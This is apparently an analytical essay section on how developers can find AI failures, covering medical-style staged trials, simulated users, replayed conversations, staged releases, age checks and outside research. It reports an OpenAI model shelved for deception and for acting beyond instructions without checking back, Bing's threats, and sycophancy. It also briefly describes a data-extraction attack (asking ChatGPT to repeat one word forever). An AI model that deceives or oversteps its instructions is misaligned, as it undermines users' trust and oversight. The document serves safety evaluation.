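*From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (Wang, Cooper and Eby, 2024) proposes a more demanding kind of staged release, modelled on the testing of medicines. A developer would first try a system with groups it is likely to affect heavily. Social scientists would watch how those groups used it in their daily work, and the developer would make changes and gradually widen access. Researchers would then follow the groups over the long term to compare predictions with results.

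Their reason is that ratings of single replies cannot show how a chatbot changes a school, a profession or a court. Within two months of ChatGPT's launch, teachers were struggling with essays it had written, and the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin had announced it was building a detector. OpenAI soon released its own, which caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If ChatGPT wrote 20 of 100 essays, the tool would flag about five of those, along with about seven that students wrote themselves. OpenAI withdrew it within six months.

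A trial in a few dozen schools would almost certainly have revealed this problem. It would have given other schools time to change their assignments before their pupils had the chatbot, even if it hadn't produced a working detector.

Such a trial would be worse at protecting people outside it. Wang and colleagues describe the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the scandal. Hood heard about the claim from concerned voters. No developer choosing groups for a trial would have thought to include him, though the developer could have given outsiders a way to complain.

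Another weakness in the comparison with medicine is that a drug keeps the same composition throughout its trial, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. If each update had needed a six-month trial, running them one after another would have taken two and a half years. A regulator could require full trials only for large changes, as already happens with the flu vaccine, whose strains change almost every year without a repeat of the full trials. But someone would have to judge which changes are large, and OpenAI had expected the sycophantic update to be "fairly subtle".

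A drug trial also tests a particular dose for a particular illness, whereas people may use the same chatbot to write a cover letter and to seek comfort after a death. No trial could cover every use. A developer could still run a trial of a feature that raises a specific concern, such as long-term memory or a more affectionate voice. It could also test one important use, such as tutoring, though pupils could still ask an approved tutoring chatbot about their depression.

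Drug trials normally include a comparison group, which Wang and colleagues' proposal lacks. Observers in a classroom may see pupils writing worse essays, but they cannot be sure that the chatbot is the cause unless similar classes are working without it. Choosing at random which schools get the chatbot first would solve this at little extra cost.

Drug trials also miss some problems. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* followed 222 medicines that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. Later safety problems led to a withdrawal, a new prominent warning or a public safety notice for 32% of them. The final round of trials usually involves at most a few thousand people, so it misses rare side effects for the same reason that small tests of chatbots miss rare failures. Even a strict trial system would therefore leave some problems to be discovered in public use, but only after the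 product had passed a serious test.

Wang and colleagues admit that the researchers would still decide which groups took part and on what terms. Some disadvantaged communities may also be especially optimistic about technology and underestimate its risks. In a drug trial, an ethics committee and a regulator limit the company's power over participants. Without similar oversight, an AI developer could choose agreeable groups and expand access regardless of what those groups reported. The proposal would also slow AI development, which Wang and colleagues consider a necessary tradeoff.

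### Simulated users and replayed conversations

If a model gives bad advice to a simulated user, nobody is hurt. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank with about 140 million customers, tests its customer service agents on simulated customers before real customers use them. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, so staff can test a change several times in a morning. The simulations revealed changes that had made an agent behave worse, failed attempts to use the bank's tools, and a set-up that lacked the component for turning an agent's text into commands.

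In its simulations, Nubank replaces any tool that would make a real change, such as to an account, with an imitation that returns a realistic answer. A simulation can therefore show that an agent tried to block the right card, but not that the bank's system would block it. It also doesn't test for delays or side effects. So the bank uses simulation to discard bad versions early, but still relies on results from real customers to decide what to deploy.

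A deeper limitation of simulated users is that they behave as their designers expect. If nobody has imagined a user who asks for an essay and slowly starts to confide in the chatbot, no simulated user will do that. Simulated users can also be more difficult than real ones, as those in OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm may have been.

Replay uses real conversations, so it doesn't need invented users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also searches the new model's replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, so the method can reveal unfamiliar faults as well as count familiar ones.

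But the new model writes only the next reply in each conversation, so the user never answers it, and everything earlier came from an older model. Replay can measure whether single replies have become more flattering, but not whether a person who receives them every evening for three months will lose touch with friends. It also works poorly for new products, because there are no old conversations in which an agent like Dots buys the wrong plane ticket.

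The people who supplied the conversations face no danger from the new model, but they may not have agreed to this use of their chats. The method also favours companies that already have many users.

### Two releases in the autumn of 2026

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which is where such faults would do the most damage.

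This is good evidence that pre-release testing can stop a launch even when stopping it is expensive. OpenAI gave up a new flagship model when its revenue had stopped growing. After the sycophantic update, it had promised to treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a launch, and it kept that promise here.

The case is weaker evidence about subtler faults. Developers now have tests for deception and for exceeding instructions, and the results were evidently too bad to dismiss easily. A model that was slightly too agreeable might still have passed. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, so outsiders cannot tell how often the company shelves a model, or how often it releases one after a similar warning.

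Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October only to a small group of people who defend computer systems against attack. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model led outside tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as a limited access scheme for governments and trusted partners. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the number of partners at more than 650. Partners must pass a background check, let only their own security teams use the tools, and keep a record of that use.

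Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, 13 days after the first release (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Thirteen days is a meaningful advantage for someone repairing a known flaw in a hospital's network, but it is only about half the length of the shortest trials that have looked for month-long effects on loneliness.

The early group also had a different purpose from a test panel. Quartz (2026) reported that when Google restricted an earlier security model in July, it said it wanted to give defenders "a head start" and to limit misuse. If the same reasoning applied to Carbon, the restriction was meant to protect other people from the model's users, and finding faults that might hurt those users was incidental. Security professionals checking code would tell Google very little about how Carbon responds to someone in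 despair.

Google reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Gemini 4 Argon, the model before it, and that alerts for severe misbehaviour in its internal coding work fell by almost 80%. These results came from Google's own testing, not from the staged release.

Both companies therefore seem to depend less on the public to discover dangers they can define and measure in advance. They are still most likely to learn about slow or personal harms through wide release. Two prominent cases cannot establish an industry trend, and only weeks earlier Meta had made its Muse agent free to download from the first day.

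### Making public use less dangerous

A developer can also keep a free plan and reduce the harm that the model's failures cause. *Age checks* let it give teenagers a more cautious version, but even a low error rate would affect millions of people. If a tenth of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are under 18 and a system judges age correctly 95% of the time, it would treat 6 million teenagers as adults and 54 million adults as teenagers. Many of those adults would then have to prove their age.

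The best evidence on how people respond to age checks comes from pornography sites. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied Google searches in American states that had begun to require the checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, but searches for a leading site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for tools that hide a user's location rose by 24%. A strict check on ChatGPT could send teenagers to a less careful chatbot. They would have less reason to leave if the check changed how ChatGPT behaved instead of shutting them out.

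*Limits on new features* can contain a fault before anyone understands it. In February 2023, long conversations with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot produced threats and declarations of love. Within days the company capped conversations at five turns, and it raised the cap as the chatbot improved. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the cap made little difference to most people. A similar limit on long emotional conversations would be harder to justify today, because some people value them, and cutting off someone in distress could itself do harm.

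*Legal protection for outside researchers* would let more people look for faults. A company's terms may forbid the prompts that a safety test requires, and a researcher who breaks those terms risks losing their account or being sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which companies would promise not to punish good-faith research, and more than 350 people signed a letter supporting it. Outsiders can find things that companies miss. In 2023 a group of researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing.

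Safe harbour needs limits, because someone planning an attack could also claim to be doing research. Longpre's group would protect only people who follow disclosure rules and avoid harming others.

*Public reporting of flaws* puts pressure on companies to act. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that disclosing a security flaw made software companies nearly two and a half times as likely to repair it at any given moment. The effect on chatbots may be smaller, because a tendency to flatter has no simple patch. Unlike the thumbs-down button, a shared reporting system could let users see whether anyone had replied. It could also warn other companies about a jailbreak, since the same one often works on several companies' models.

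*Donated conversations* give outsiders some of the evidence that only companies now hold. WildChat showed that volunteers' chats can reveal jailbreaks and confirm that a fix has worked. People can also download their ChatGPT history and give it to researchers along with answers to a questionnaire, so the researchers can compare what the chatbot said with how the person was doing. Donors may differ from other users, as WildChat's did.

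### How the alternatives compare

The measures in the previous section limit the damage from public use. The table covers methods that could partly replace public use as a way to find failures.

| Method | Finds best | Tends to miss | Who carries the risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid red teams and bounties | Severe misuse, jailbreaks, faults that need an expert | Slow harms and ordinary confusion | Testers, who may see disturbing material | Wages or prizes; about $350 million a year for the imagined team of 1,000 |
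| Organised public events | Faults that depend on local or specialist knowledge | Rare failures and long conversations | Volunteers, for a few hours | Organisers' time and unpaid work |
| Opt-in trials | Everyday faults, and slow harms if the trial lasts for months | Effects on people who do not volunteer | Participants who have agreed to it | Under $1 million in payments for 10,000 people over four weeks, plus staff |
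| Staged release | Common failures in real use, and rarer ones as the group grows | Harms that the review does not measure | Early users, who may not know they are early | Delay for everyone else |
| Simulated users | Faults that a new version introduces | Behaviour that designers did not imagine, and real side effects | Nobody directly | Computing and engineering |
| Replay of past conversations | Changes in how often a model misbehaves | Users' reactions, and faults in new kinds of product | Nobody directly, but users lose some privacy | Computing, and a large store of real conversations |
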